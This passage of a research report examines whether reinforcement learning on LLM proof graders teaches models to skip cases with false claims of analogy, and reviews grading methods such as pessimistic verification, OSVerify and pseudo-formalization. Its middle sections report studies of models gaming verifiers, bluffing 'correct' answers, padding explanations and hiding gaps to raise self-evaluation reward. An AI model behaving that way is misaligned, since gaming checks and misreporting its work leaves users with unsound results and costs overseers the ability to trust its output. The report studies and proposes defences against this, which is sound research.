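With frontier models, the same procedure also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections. These results suggest that current models can recognise many errors that they miss when reviewing a whole paper, which makes a simple lack of ability a less likely explanation for the misses. However, 11 preprints is a small sample, and it's unclear from the published account whether any of the mistakes was a false claim of analogy.

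More capable models may also be more suspicious. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, and some lists included a wrong item or lacked a correct one. Small models caught wrong items six to seven times as often as missing ones, while a frontier model caught them about 1.5 times as often. On lists that an algorithm defined exactly, the frontier model caught 94% of the wrong items. It suggested additions to 64% of the incomplete lists, but also to 54% of the complete ones. After adjustment for these false alarms, its advantage on missing items was too small to distinguish from zero.

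A proof grader could improve in the same misleading way. If it flagged nearly every "similarly", it would catch more false analogies and reject more sound ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers would need pairs of proofs that share a worked case and a claim of analogy but differ in whether the claim is true. The earlier max-and-min statements about x + y and x − y form a simple pair. The case x ≥ y has almost the same proof in both, but the other case is analogous only for x + y. A useful test would need many harder pairs, including some whose omitted case is true but needs a different argument.

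Researchers could then change one feature at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the omitted cases, errors included | No text to find fault with | Graders catch errors that they had passed |
| Add headings and named lemmas to the same argument | Credit for looking complete | Scores for invalid proofs rise |
| Ask for one overall judgment instead of separate points | Points that should fall together | Scores for invalid proofs fall |
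| Reword the claim in an unusual way | A familiar phrase | Graders accept fewer false claims |
| Add correct routine detail to the worked case | Length | Graders accept more false claims |

Each version would need both true and false claims of analogy, because a grader that rejected every such claim would catch all the false ones without checking any.

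## Does training on graders' approval teach models to skip cases?

Training on graders' approval could teach models to skip cases, but no study found so far has shown that it does. A short calculation shows when skipping cases earns a higher average score than proving them. In experiments on simpler tasks, models have learned to neglect whatever a checker ignores. Two systems trained to write natural-language proofs leave gaps, but it is unclear whether the training caused them.

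### How the training works

*QED-Nano* used a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 proofs of the same problem, and the grader scores each one. The training program compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model so that proofs that scored above average become more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all 16 scores are the same, the model learns nothing from that problem.

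The adjustment depends only on the scores. If a proof that contains "the remaining cases are analogous" scores above the group's average, every sentence in it becomes more likely, including that one, whether or not the claim is true. A grader that gives every proof one point too many does no harm, because the comparisons within the group stay the same, but leniency towards one kind of sentence changes them.

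### When skipping pays

Suppose that a problem has k cases, that the model proves each one correctly with probability p, and that a proof earns either full marks or nothing. A proof that writes out every case succeeds with probability pᵏ. The model could instead prove one case and claim that the others are analogous. If the grader accepts that claim with probability a, the shortcut succeeds with probability pa. Skipping therefore wins when pa > pᵏ, or

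a > p^(k−1).

With p = 0.8, k = 4 and a = 0.7, full proofs succeed 41% of the time and the shortcut succeeds 56% of the time. The table shows how often a grader must accept the claim for skipping cases to succeed more often than a full proof.

| Chance of proving each case | 2 cases | 4 cases | 6 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
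| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The formula assumes that the cases succeed or fail independently. If the cases are symmetric, a model that has proved one can copy the argument into the rest, so a full proof succeeds with probability *p* and skipping never does better. The incentive to skip is strongest when the cases need different arguments, which is also when the claim of analogy is wrong. A careful grader might be more suspicious of such claims, which would lower *a*.

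The cases need not be independent. Let q be the probability that a model which has proved the worked case could also prove all the omitted ones. Skipping them earns more reward on average when a, the probability that the grader accepts the shortcut, is greater than q. For the theorem that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite for n > 1, q is roughly the chance of finding the factorisation for odd n. If that chance is 0.2 and the grader accepts "the odd case is similar" three times in ten, the model does better by skipping the odd case.

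The formula also assumes that the grader judges every written case correctly. Real graders miss errors in written cases too, which makes skipping less attractive. If a grader passes 40% of wrongly argued cases, each written case passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Full proofs then succeed 60% of the time and the shortcut 62%, so skipping cases has almost no advantage.

Partial credit can reward skipping cases even when the grader notices every gap. Suppose the grader takes off one point out of seven for omitted cases and gives two points to any proof with a wrong case. If there are k = 4 cases and the model has an independent probability p = 0.8 of getting each one it writes out right, full proofs average 4.0 points and proofs that write out only one case average 5.2.

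Training can also raise p. At p = 0.9, full proofs succeed 66% of the time and the shortcut 63%, so the incentive reverses to favor full proofs. But a model that has stopped writing out the cases gets no practice in proving them.

### A test of the inequality

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested almost the same inequality on small models. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the function fail, which a program checks. The answer "correct" earns a fixed reward b without any check. A valid failing input earns r, and the model finds one with probability p. On a buggy function, the honest answer therefore earns pr on average and answering "correct" earns b, so honesty should survive when pr/b > 1. With r = 1, b = a and p^(k−1) in place of p, this becomes the condition under which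 writing out every case earns more on average than skipping cases.

The experiments covered seven conditions, including logic puzzles, code, and school mathematics problems where the model could answer "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. Runs with pr/b well below 1 usually collapsed, but some just below 1 did not.

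To find out why, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. They ran nine matched pairs on the logic puzzles, all starting below the threshold. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended in between. The checker rewarded only valid answers, so the model got better at producing them, sometimes quickly enough to pass the threshold before bluffs replaced honest attempts.

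The order of training also mattered. One model trained at pr/b = 0.92 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and recovered only to between 20% and 47%. When it first trained under a reward that gave nothing for unproved answers, it stayed at least 67% honest under the same later rewards. For proofs, this suggests starting with a grader that gives no credit for unproved cases, and relaxing the rule once the model can prove them.

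Many claims of analogy are sound, and rewarding those might also encourage false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar effect with code, where rewarding models for calling correct functions "correct" also pushed them towards saying it of buggy ones. At pr/b = 1.25, one model identified 26% of the buggy functions after ten steps. When they removed the correct functions from training, it identified 92%, but by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy. In proofs, the *QED-Nano* marking scheme that gives a point for writing "similarly" at a second corner of a triangle rewards a sound use, but the model might start writing it in problems without that symmetry.

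These experiments were designed to always reward bluffing, whereas a proof grader sometimes rejects a claim that the remaining cases are analogous. The models also chose between only two fixed verdicts, while there are many more ways to hide a gap in a proof.

### Learning what the checker ignores

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task with six independent parts. The model received six digits and a table of rules for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the full answer had 12 digits. The checker compared only the final pair with the correct one. Every prompt also contained a hint in which the final pair was right but something earlier was wrong.

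Before reinforcement learning, the model, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained on a mixture of correct solutions, copies of the hint and answers with a wrong final digit. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of its answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share with all six replacements right fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Nearly all the accepted answers therefore had a correct last replacement and at least one error in the other five.

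Moya and colleagues then added audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was completely correct, and used them to steer training away from accepted errors. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the final answers were correct, and the average number of audits per run fell from 293 to 72.

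They also proved that accepted errors can't be detected from the checker's own records, because the records would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Likewise, a rising score from a proof grader doesn't show whether the proofs skip cases. Someone or something other than the grader has to check at least some of the skipped cases.

The result also depended on how often the model took the shortcut before training. In a simulation without a language model, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved along with the reward when that share was 10%, but declined throughout when it was 50%. A model that already skips many cases may therefore be at greater risk of becoming less correct.

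This experiment made the shortcut unusually easy, because the model had seen it demonstrated and could copy a wrong answer from the prompt. The checker also ignored the first five replacements, whereas a proof grader at least reads the sentence that stands in for the omitted cases.

Models can find shortcuts without such help. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles in which the task is to find a general rule for which trains go east and which go west, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a checker that looks only at the labels. Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming the trains and cars, because a general rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't.

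GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models together gave 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. This fits the inequality, because a shortcut gains value as the honest method becomes less likely to succeed. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, never used the shortcut.

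Those models differ from GPT-5-mini in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. With the label checker, a gap opened midway through training between the share of answers that passed and the share that still passed after the trains were renamed, and it kept widening. With a checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the flawed checker caused the shortcuts, though only for one kind of puzzle and with a program as the checker. The shortcut also differs from a false analogy, because it replaces a general rule with a list of individual instances, while a false analogy treats one case as representative of all of them.

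A flawed reward can even make answers longer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which of ten features mattered. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on this checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

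The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Similarly, a proof grader that rewards the appearance of completeness could encourage long proofs that include routine detail but omit the hard cases. In all ten repeat runs, training with this checker gave the model a lower true score than training on the exact score, though the size of the difference varied.

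Some of the flawed checkers did no harm, including one that used a language model to identify the cited features. The important factor was how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations, which Arunkumar and colleagues measured before any training. The checker that led to padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. Researchers could measure the same rate for a proof grader by giving it pairs of proofs, one with a true claim of analogy and one with a false claim.

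None of these experiments used a language model to grade a long written argument. *OPD Before RL* (2026) comes closer, since it used a language model to score free text against a list of criteria. As reinforcement learning went on, responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the criteria even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. A claim that the remaining cases are analogous is narrower, but it also asserts that the work is complete without showing it.

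### Two systems trained to write proofs

*QED-Nano* started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. The team fine-tuned it on proofs by a much larger model, DeepSeekMath-V2, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B scored each proof using a marking scheme but no reference solution. The main protection against bluffing was an instruction in the grader's prompt not to credit unjustified claims.

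An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a score. But the evaluator compared the proofs with grades from Gemini 3 Pro, while the model had trained on grades from GPT-OSS-20B. If a proof exploited a weakness peculiar to GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini and the evaluator might both give it a low score, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

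Several of the proofs had gaps that resemble omitted cases. In a problem about polynomials, one step held only for m > 2, so the model missed solutions with m = 2. Gemini gave this proof 6 points, and the evaluator gave it 4. In a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the model asserted without proof what happens for odd n when f(2) is 1 or 2. In another, a version of the system that judged and rewrote its own work replaced a major calculation with "A straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification". Gemini gave that solution 7 points, and the evaluator gave it 0, partly because the algebra was also wrong. The team did not consider this replacement deliberate reward hacking, since other models had often tried similar approaches.

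The starting model's proofs had more obvious flaws. It once assumed that a triangle was isosceles although the problem concerned all triangles, so it had skipped cases before any training on proof scores. The evaluator found *QED-Nano*'s proofs more explicit and easier to follow. One would expect the opposite if training on proof scores had taught it to skip steps, but the fine-tuning may explain the improvement.

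Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a system with more protections. It trains its own grader on proofs scored by experts. A complete proof earns 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details earns 0.5, and a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions earns 0. The model must also evaluate its own proof and predict the score. For a correctly formatted answer, the reward is

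0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-evaluation score.

The self-evaluation score is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the grader's score, and the second is a rating of the quality of the model's analysis.

This formula rewards honesty more than hiding a gap only if the grader is good enough at finding gaps. Suppose a proof has a gap that should reduce its score to 0.5, and the analysis always gets the top quality rating. If the grader finds the gap, a model that admits it gets a reward of 0.62, and one that predicts a perfect score gets 0.50. If the grader misses the gap, the rewards are 0.88 and 1, respectively. Hiding the gap therefore gets a higher reward on average if the grader misses it more than half the time. Giving a lower quality rating to an analysis that ignores the gap would reduce the reward for hiding it.

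Shao and colleagues also train a second model to check whether the errors the grader reports are real. They retrain the grader as the proofs improve, using many separate readings of each new proof to label it. This can catch a phrase that one reading missed. But if every reading misses a false analogy, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the grader learns to accept it.

During development, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. After training, it typically identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete. Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, so its own grader was not the only judge of its success. Neither this work nor *QED-Nano* appears to have counted skipped cases before and after training, so it is unknown whether the training changed how often the models skip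 cases.

### Other reasons to skip a case

Models could learn to write "similarly" by imitating human prose. Fine-tuning on another model's proofs can also pass on that model's habits. In either case, the model would use the word before any grader had rewarded it, though reinforcement learning could still make it more frequent.

Earlier training on final answers may also teach models to skip cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer makes guessing and checking better than giving up, and says a controlled training experiment would be the natural test. Such a reward doesn't penalise a model for leaving out a true case. The *QED-Nano* evaluator blamed this kind of training for the starting model's circular arguments and unjustified simplifications.

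Length limits may also encourage omissions, because a model that skips cases is more likely to finish within the limit. *QED-Nano* allowed 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, including the reasoning before the final proof. The fine-tuned model often rambled, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its attempts ran into the limit. However, when the team applied reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, the outputs grew longer, so this kind of training doesn't always favour brevity.

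Some models may simply tend to write short proofs. Among correct solutions, Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 3.5 times as wordy as necessary, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were the most concise. Prompting could change the style, though it often moderately reduced correctness. A concise proof need not have a gap, but brevity makes gaps harder to spot. The *QED-Nano* evaluator noted that "A direct computation gives" would be acceptable from an expert mathematician but makes a language model's proof much harder to verify.

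Finally, the model may be honestly mistaken. The missed solutions with m = 2 look more like an oversight than a bluff, and a mathematician could make the same error.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the same problems to successive training checkpoints and count how many claims of analogy each makes and how many are false. Simple phrase matching, which *OPD Before RL* used to find claims of correctness, could count the claims. If imitation is the whole explanation, false claims should be common from the start and should not increase during reinforcement learning. If graders' approval is responsible, false claims should increase, mainly where the omitted cases are hard to prove and the grader is likely to accept the claim.

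An increase alone would not rule out the other causes, so the experiment would need a second copy of the model, trained with a grader that gives no credit for an unproved case unless the proof justifies reducing it to a proved case. A third copy with a higher length limit would test whether the limit matters. Researchers could also prompt each checkpoint to write out the cases it had labeled analogous. If it usually proves them, it probably left them out for brevity, but if it usually fails, it was skipping cases it could not prove.

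Honest error is harder to distinguish from bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, then applied it to ten models whose honesty on the logic puzzles had collapsed. Given one puzzle of each kind, it still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models' internal activity still differed between the two kinds even though their answers no longer reflected the difference. A similar classifier for sound and false analogies could show whether a model can tell the difference when it writes a false one. The classifier might find nothing if the model never examined the omitted case, and the model's claim would then be neither a considered mistake nor a deliberate bluff.

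The count of skipped cases should include those that a proof leaves out without comment. If a grader penalised the word "analogous", a model could learn to drop the word and still skip the case, and phrase matching would count that as an improvement.

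## How can a grader check the omitted cases?

A grader can test a claim of analogy directly, in five steps:

1. List the cases that the problem requires, working from the problem rather than the proof.
2. Check that the worked and omitted cases together cover everything, including equal values, zero and the smallest allowed numbers.
3. For each omitted case, write down the exact substitution that turns the worked case into it.
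4. Repeat each line of the worked case under that substitution. Check that the reason for the line still holds, and that the last line is the required statement.
5. Try small numbers in every omitted case.

The list in step 1 has to come from the problem as the solver received it. The AI judge of the Euclid proofs wrongly reported a missing case about cubes because it compared the proofs with a fuller version of the theorem.

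Take the inequality a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca², which is false in half the orders. The worked case, a ≥ b ≥ c, has two lines. The left side minus the right side equals (a − b)(b − c)(a − c), and all three factors are at least zero. The six orders cover every triple, so steps 1 and 2 find nothing wrong. For the order b ≥ a ≥ c, the substitution swaps a and b. Repeating the proof then gives

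(b − a)(a − c)(b − c) ≥ 0,

which is true, but it proves that ab² + bc² + ca² ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a. The two sides have changed places, so the check fails at the end of step 4. A grader who keeps the original inequality and reuses only the reasoning gets stuck slightly earlier, because a − b is no longer at least zero. The table shows all five omitted orders.

| Omitted order | (a, b, c) becomes | What the repeated proof shows | Test values | Left and right sides |
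|---|---|---|---|---|
| b ≥ c ≥ a | (b, c, a) | The required inequality | (1, 3, 2) | 25 and 23 |
| c ≥ a ≥ b | (c, a, b) | The required inequality | (2, 1, 3) | 25 and 23 |
| b ≥ a ≥ c | (b, a, c) | The reverse | (2, 3, 1) | 23 and 25 |
| a ≥ c ≥ b | (a, c, b) | The reverse | (3, 1, 2) | 23 and 25 |
| c ≥ b ≥ a | (c, b, a) | The reverse | (1, 2, 3) | 23 and 25 |

Trying numbers is often the quickest step, so a grader may want to do it first. One counterexample disproves the statement, but a run of successes proves little. The proof that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite passes every numerical test, but it fails step 4 for odd n because its first line, that both terms are even, is false there. The grader then knows that the cases are not analogous, but not whether the statement itself is false.

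Nobody appears to have measured how well models carry out this procedure. Researchers have tested methods that look for errors of every kind, but they do not report separate results for claims of analogy. The results do show how to make a model examine one sentence more closely, and how many sound proofs it rejects as a result.

### Rejecting a proof when any check objects

The simplest way to catch more errors is to have a model read a proof several times and reject the proof if the model finds a fault in any reading. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* and call it pessimistic verification. They reason that a model often misses a real error, but usually has a good reason when it reports one. A majority vote would discard an error that the model found in only one of eight readings, and in their tests majority voting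 barely improved on a single reading.

Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, rather than repeating the same reading, and stops as soon as a check finds an error. With three rounds, a proof gets at most seven checks. In the later rounds the model still sees the whole solution but judges only one piece at a time. That could help with a claim of analogy, because the claim makes up more of a short piece than of a long proof.

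Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. With a single reading, the model accepted 92.3% of the valid solutions and, judging from the combined score they report, rejected about 68% of the invalid ones. In the three-round version, it rejected 84.2% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 85.7% of the valid ones.

Some of those rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected but that were labeled valid in the benchmark. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the original markers had missed. Six had minor errors, and in four the objection was nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. So the same rule can be useful with one model and mostly harmful with another.

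Nie and colleagues judged pessimistic voting by a stricter standard. They capped the share of valid solutions that a grader may reject at 0%, 5% or 10%, and measured how many invalid solutions it could reject within that limit. With 16 whole-proof readings, pessimistic voting rejected more than 10% of valid solutions on both the Putnam problems and the First Proof research problems, whether it used GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5-mini. It did better on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5-mini stayed within every limit and rejected 82.9% of the invalid solutions.

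A short calculation shows why the rule is so fragile. If each reading has a 5% chance of objecting to a valid proof, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 objects is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

To keep the total below 5%, each reading could wrongly object no more than about 0.3% of the time. The true figure may be lower than 56%, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes and its readings are therefore not independent. Nie and colleagues tested only repeated readings of the whole proof, not the version that divides it into pieces.

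### Finding an error and checking it separately

OSVerify, the two-prompt procedure of Nie and colleagues, is also pessimistic, but it counts an error against the proof only if a second call confirms it. They expected this to work because checking a suspected error is a narrower task than searching the whole solution for one.

The model divides the solution into two parts, then divides each part again, giving up to seven overlapping pieces including the whole. It lists possible errors in each piece with the full problem and solution in view. For each suspected error, it must identify the text at fault and explain why the step fails. If a justification is missing, the model must state what remains unproved, since "not shown" is too vague. It may call the whole solution incomplete only when reading the whole, because any fragment of a correct proof looks incomplete.

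In the second stage, the model judges the severity of each suspected error 16 times. A proof's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A counterexample counts only if it satisfies every assumption of the claim it is meant to refute. The prompt also distinguishes a missing derivation from a false conclusion, and forbids the model from excusing a real error by rewriting the solution into a better one.

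For the false cyclic inequality, a good first-stage report would include the fact that swapping a and b reverses the inequality, and the counterexample (2, 3, 1), which gives 23 ≥ 25. The second stage would then only have to check the arithmetic. If the report just listed five orders as lacking a proof, the second stage would have as much work as before.

Nie and colleagues used AUROC to measure the advantage of the narrower question. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the First Proof problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors. The comparison somewhat favors the second task. That task excludes errors that the first stage never found, and GPT-6 Astra, rather than a person, decided which suspected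 errors were substantial.

The results for complete solutions include those missed errors. This table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. A zero means the method could not stay within the 5% limit.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Pessimistic voting, 16 readings | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
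| Voting with the best threshold, 16 readings | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained second stage | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

For the last row, Nie and colleagues trained the second stage on 1,687 suspected errors, some substantial and some not.

The benefit for human reviewers depends on how rare valid proofs are. If a share p of the candidates is valid, and the grader rejects a share r of the invalid ones and f of the valid ones, the average number of proofs that an expert has to read for each valid one is

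1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

Suppose one candidate in ten is valid and f is 5%. Without a grader, the expert reads ten proofs for each valid one. With the Putnam figures, voting reduces this to 6.8 and OSVerify to 3.8.

A grader might do well on the Putnam set partly by recognising polished human writing, because all 50 valid solutions were official ones and models wrote all 58 invalid ones. Hard2Verify avoids this problem, since models wrote all of its solutions, and OSVerify's lead over voting there is smaller but still clear. Training the second stage raised the Putnam score a lot but slightly lowered the Hard2Verify score, as one would expect if some of the Putnam gain came from recognising style.

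Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing. When they instead set the threshold with 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none of them. Too many of the 100 valid solutions had received a unanimous vote to reject, so even a unanimous vote was not strong enough evidence.

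OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, roughly half of them in the second stage. Using the same number of tokens for more votes would not have matched OSVerify's performance. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting with its best settings rejected 41.4% of the invalid solutions, while OSVerify with its best settings rejected 86.2%.

In all 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. This is good evidence that the method can find real errors in research. The review provides less evidence about false alarms, because Nie and colleagues report the confirmed mistakes but not how many other objections the experts dismissed.

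### Does a stricter format expose the omitted case?

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof before checking it, which OSVerify does not do. The new version is still in ordinary language but borrows some of the structure of formal proofs. It is divided into blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that any other results the block cites are correct. A further model call compares the reported errors with the original proof and removes those that the rewriting introduced. The team can repeat the process several times and combine the errors, as in pessimistic verification.

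The format makes it harder to treat a result as proving more than it does. One solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem proved that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma took this to mean that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Once the two statements were in separate blocks, the model detected the difference.

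A faithful rewrite may also make an omitted case easier to see. Suppose the proof about n⁴ + 4ⁿ ends with "the odd case is similar". The rewrite could contain one block for even n, with its argument, and another for odd n. The instructions for the research-proof version forbid the model to add reasoning or drop any sentence, and where the original gives no justification, the argument should read "None". The odd case would then be stated in full, with "None" as its argument.

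The instructions recommend separating different kinds of argument but do not require one block per case, so a single block could state the result for every n > 1 and include "the odd case is similar" in its argument. If the original proof never mentions odd n, a faithful rewrite has no block for it. The model may still find the omission when it checks whether the blocks together imply the theorem. Research proofs also get a separate check for whether the submission covers "only one branch of a required dichotomy".

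Even when the omitted case has its own block, the model may accept it for the wrong reason. Under the instructions for research proofs, the model has to try to fill a gap before objecting, and to accept an empty proof if the context and standard knowledge are enough. It could use Sophie Germain's identity to supply the factorisation for odd n and approve the block, even though the original proof relied on the argument for even n. The verdict alone wouldn't reveal this, but the model has to record how it filled the gap, so someone who reads the record could discover it.

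The model can also make the opposite mistake and flag a sound analogy. When it checks a block, it sees what the other blocks state but not how they prove it, so it can't see the proof that "similarly" refers to. It must either work out the case from scratch or report a gap, and the later comparison with the original would have to correct a false gap.

A writer can avoid both problems by turning the shared argument into a lemma. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that a² = 2b² for whole numbers a and b with no common factor. It shows that a is even, writes a = 2k to get b² = 2k², and concludes that b is even by the same logic. The lemma would be that if r and s are whole numbers with r² = 2s², then r is even. The proof then applies it once with r = a and s = b, and once with r = b and s = k. Anyone can check the premises of both applications, so the proof no longer relies on a claim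 of analogy. This method would also expose the error in the proof of the false cyclic inequality, because applying its worked case to b ≥ a ≥ c plainly gives the wrong inequality.

Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in their format from the start, which would make such lemmas more natural. An automatic rewriter has more difficulty with them because it must not improve the proof it rewrites.

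In tests, the method did better than asking a model to judge the original proof, though the size of the gain varied. On 16 research proofs from First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in one run with the new format and 54% without it. In both cases, about three-quarters of the errors it reported were real. The sample is small, and another model decided which reports matched the referees' errors. The team checked eight of those matches and disagreed with two.

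On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, the two approaches found a similar share of the incorrect steps, but the new format produced 28% fewer false objections per proof. On 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both approaches missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

One run on a Hard2Verify proof cost about 17 cents, compared with 2 cents for a direct judgment. On a whole research paper, a run cost 97 cents and a direct judgment cost 9 cents.

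Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the final comparison with the original proof, the method did worse than a direct judgment, so many of its objections to individual blocks must have been spurious. In another variant, the model judged each original step with only the problem for context. This also did badly, as one would expect for any step that depends on earlier ones, including every step that relies on "similarly".

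### Writing out each step

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) has a model check a step by expanding it. The model must reach the same conclusion by the same route in more detail, and it lists what the expansion uses: statements from the proof that apply at that point, results from the literature, and routine background such as arithmetic. It marks the step as verified if the expansion is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. To mark the step as flawed, it must name a specific false statement or invalid inference and then re-examine the objection. A step that meets neither standard stays open.

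Two of Sun's rules apply to omitted cases. The first is that an assumption made for one case no longer holds when that case ends, and lemmas that relied on it may no longer hold either. In the proof about n⁴ + 4ⁿ, the model could not carry "both terms are even" over to odd n. The second is that a step does not count as verified if the model has replaced the original inference with a different argument. So even if the model can produce the factorisation for odd n, it should not use it to approve "the odd case is similar". Of the tested methods, this is the only one whose instructions clearly distinguish a true statement from a sound analogy.

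A sound analogy can pass. Sun's example is the proof about √2, which says that b² is even by "the same logic as before". The model would expand this line in two sentences, replacing a with b and b with k in the earlier argument. That argument relied on b being a whole number, so the new one relies on k being a whole number, which follows from a being even.

Sun tested the method with a version of GPT-5.4 on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. In each of three trials, the method rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also three of the valid ones. In one problem, a proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated condition allows to be zero but experts assume are positive. Sun attributes all three false rejections to unstated conventions like this one. Claims of analogy could cause false rejections too, since "similarly" often relies on conventions that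 experts do not write down.

The same model also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, nine valid and nine invalid, with a simpler procedure in which it checked them one sentence at a time without the strict rules. With the rules, it correctly rejected one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a plain request to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that it had seen discussions of these problems during training. Because there were so few proofs and Gemini may have seen the problems discussed, the test can't show which method is best.

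The strict method also takes a lot of work. The model writes a separate file for every step and can split a step into smaller ones. It may return to the open steps many times, and it rejects the proof only after five attempts in a row without progress.

### Asking the author to expand the cases

A grader can ask the model that wrote the proof to write out the omitted cases in full, and then check those instead of working out every case itself. The expansion should not contain another "similarly" unless it gives the exact substitution.

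If the grader asks for the omitted cases and the model proves them all correctly, the grader has a complete proof but still doesn't know whether the first version was sound. To find out, it has to compare the new proofs with the worked case. If each line comes from the worked case by substitution, the original claim was correct. If the proof for odd n uses Sophie Germain's identity, the statement is true and the new proof is valid, but the claim that the odd case was similar was false. The model may have found the factorisation only when the grader asked for the missing case.

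Models can be good at repairing their proofs, as Claude Opus 4.6 was with its errors in Euclid, but a successful repair does not make the original proof correct.

Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose of the verdict. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept the repaired proof. A benchmark that measures how often models write complete proofs should score the first version, and so should training meant to discourage false claims of analogy. If any successful expansion earned full marks, a model would face no penalty for omitting cases until a grader requested them. Scoring the two versions separately would avoid this.

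A failed expansion is harder to interpret. It may contain a counterexample, which settles the question, but the model may also have run out of space or been unable to prove a true case. The grader can sometimes distinguish these possibilities by testing small numbers. If no counterexample turns up, the grader can say only that the case remains unproved.

The grader could also write out the omitted cases itself or ask a third model to do so. Success would show that a competent reader can fill the gap, which is the criterion in some severity policies, but not that the author could have filled it.

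### The cost of rejecting sound analogies

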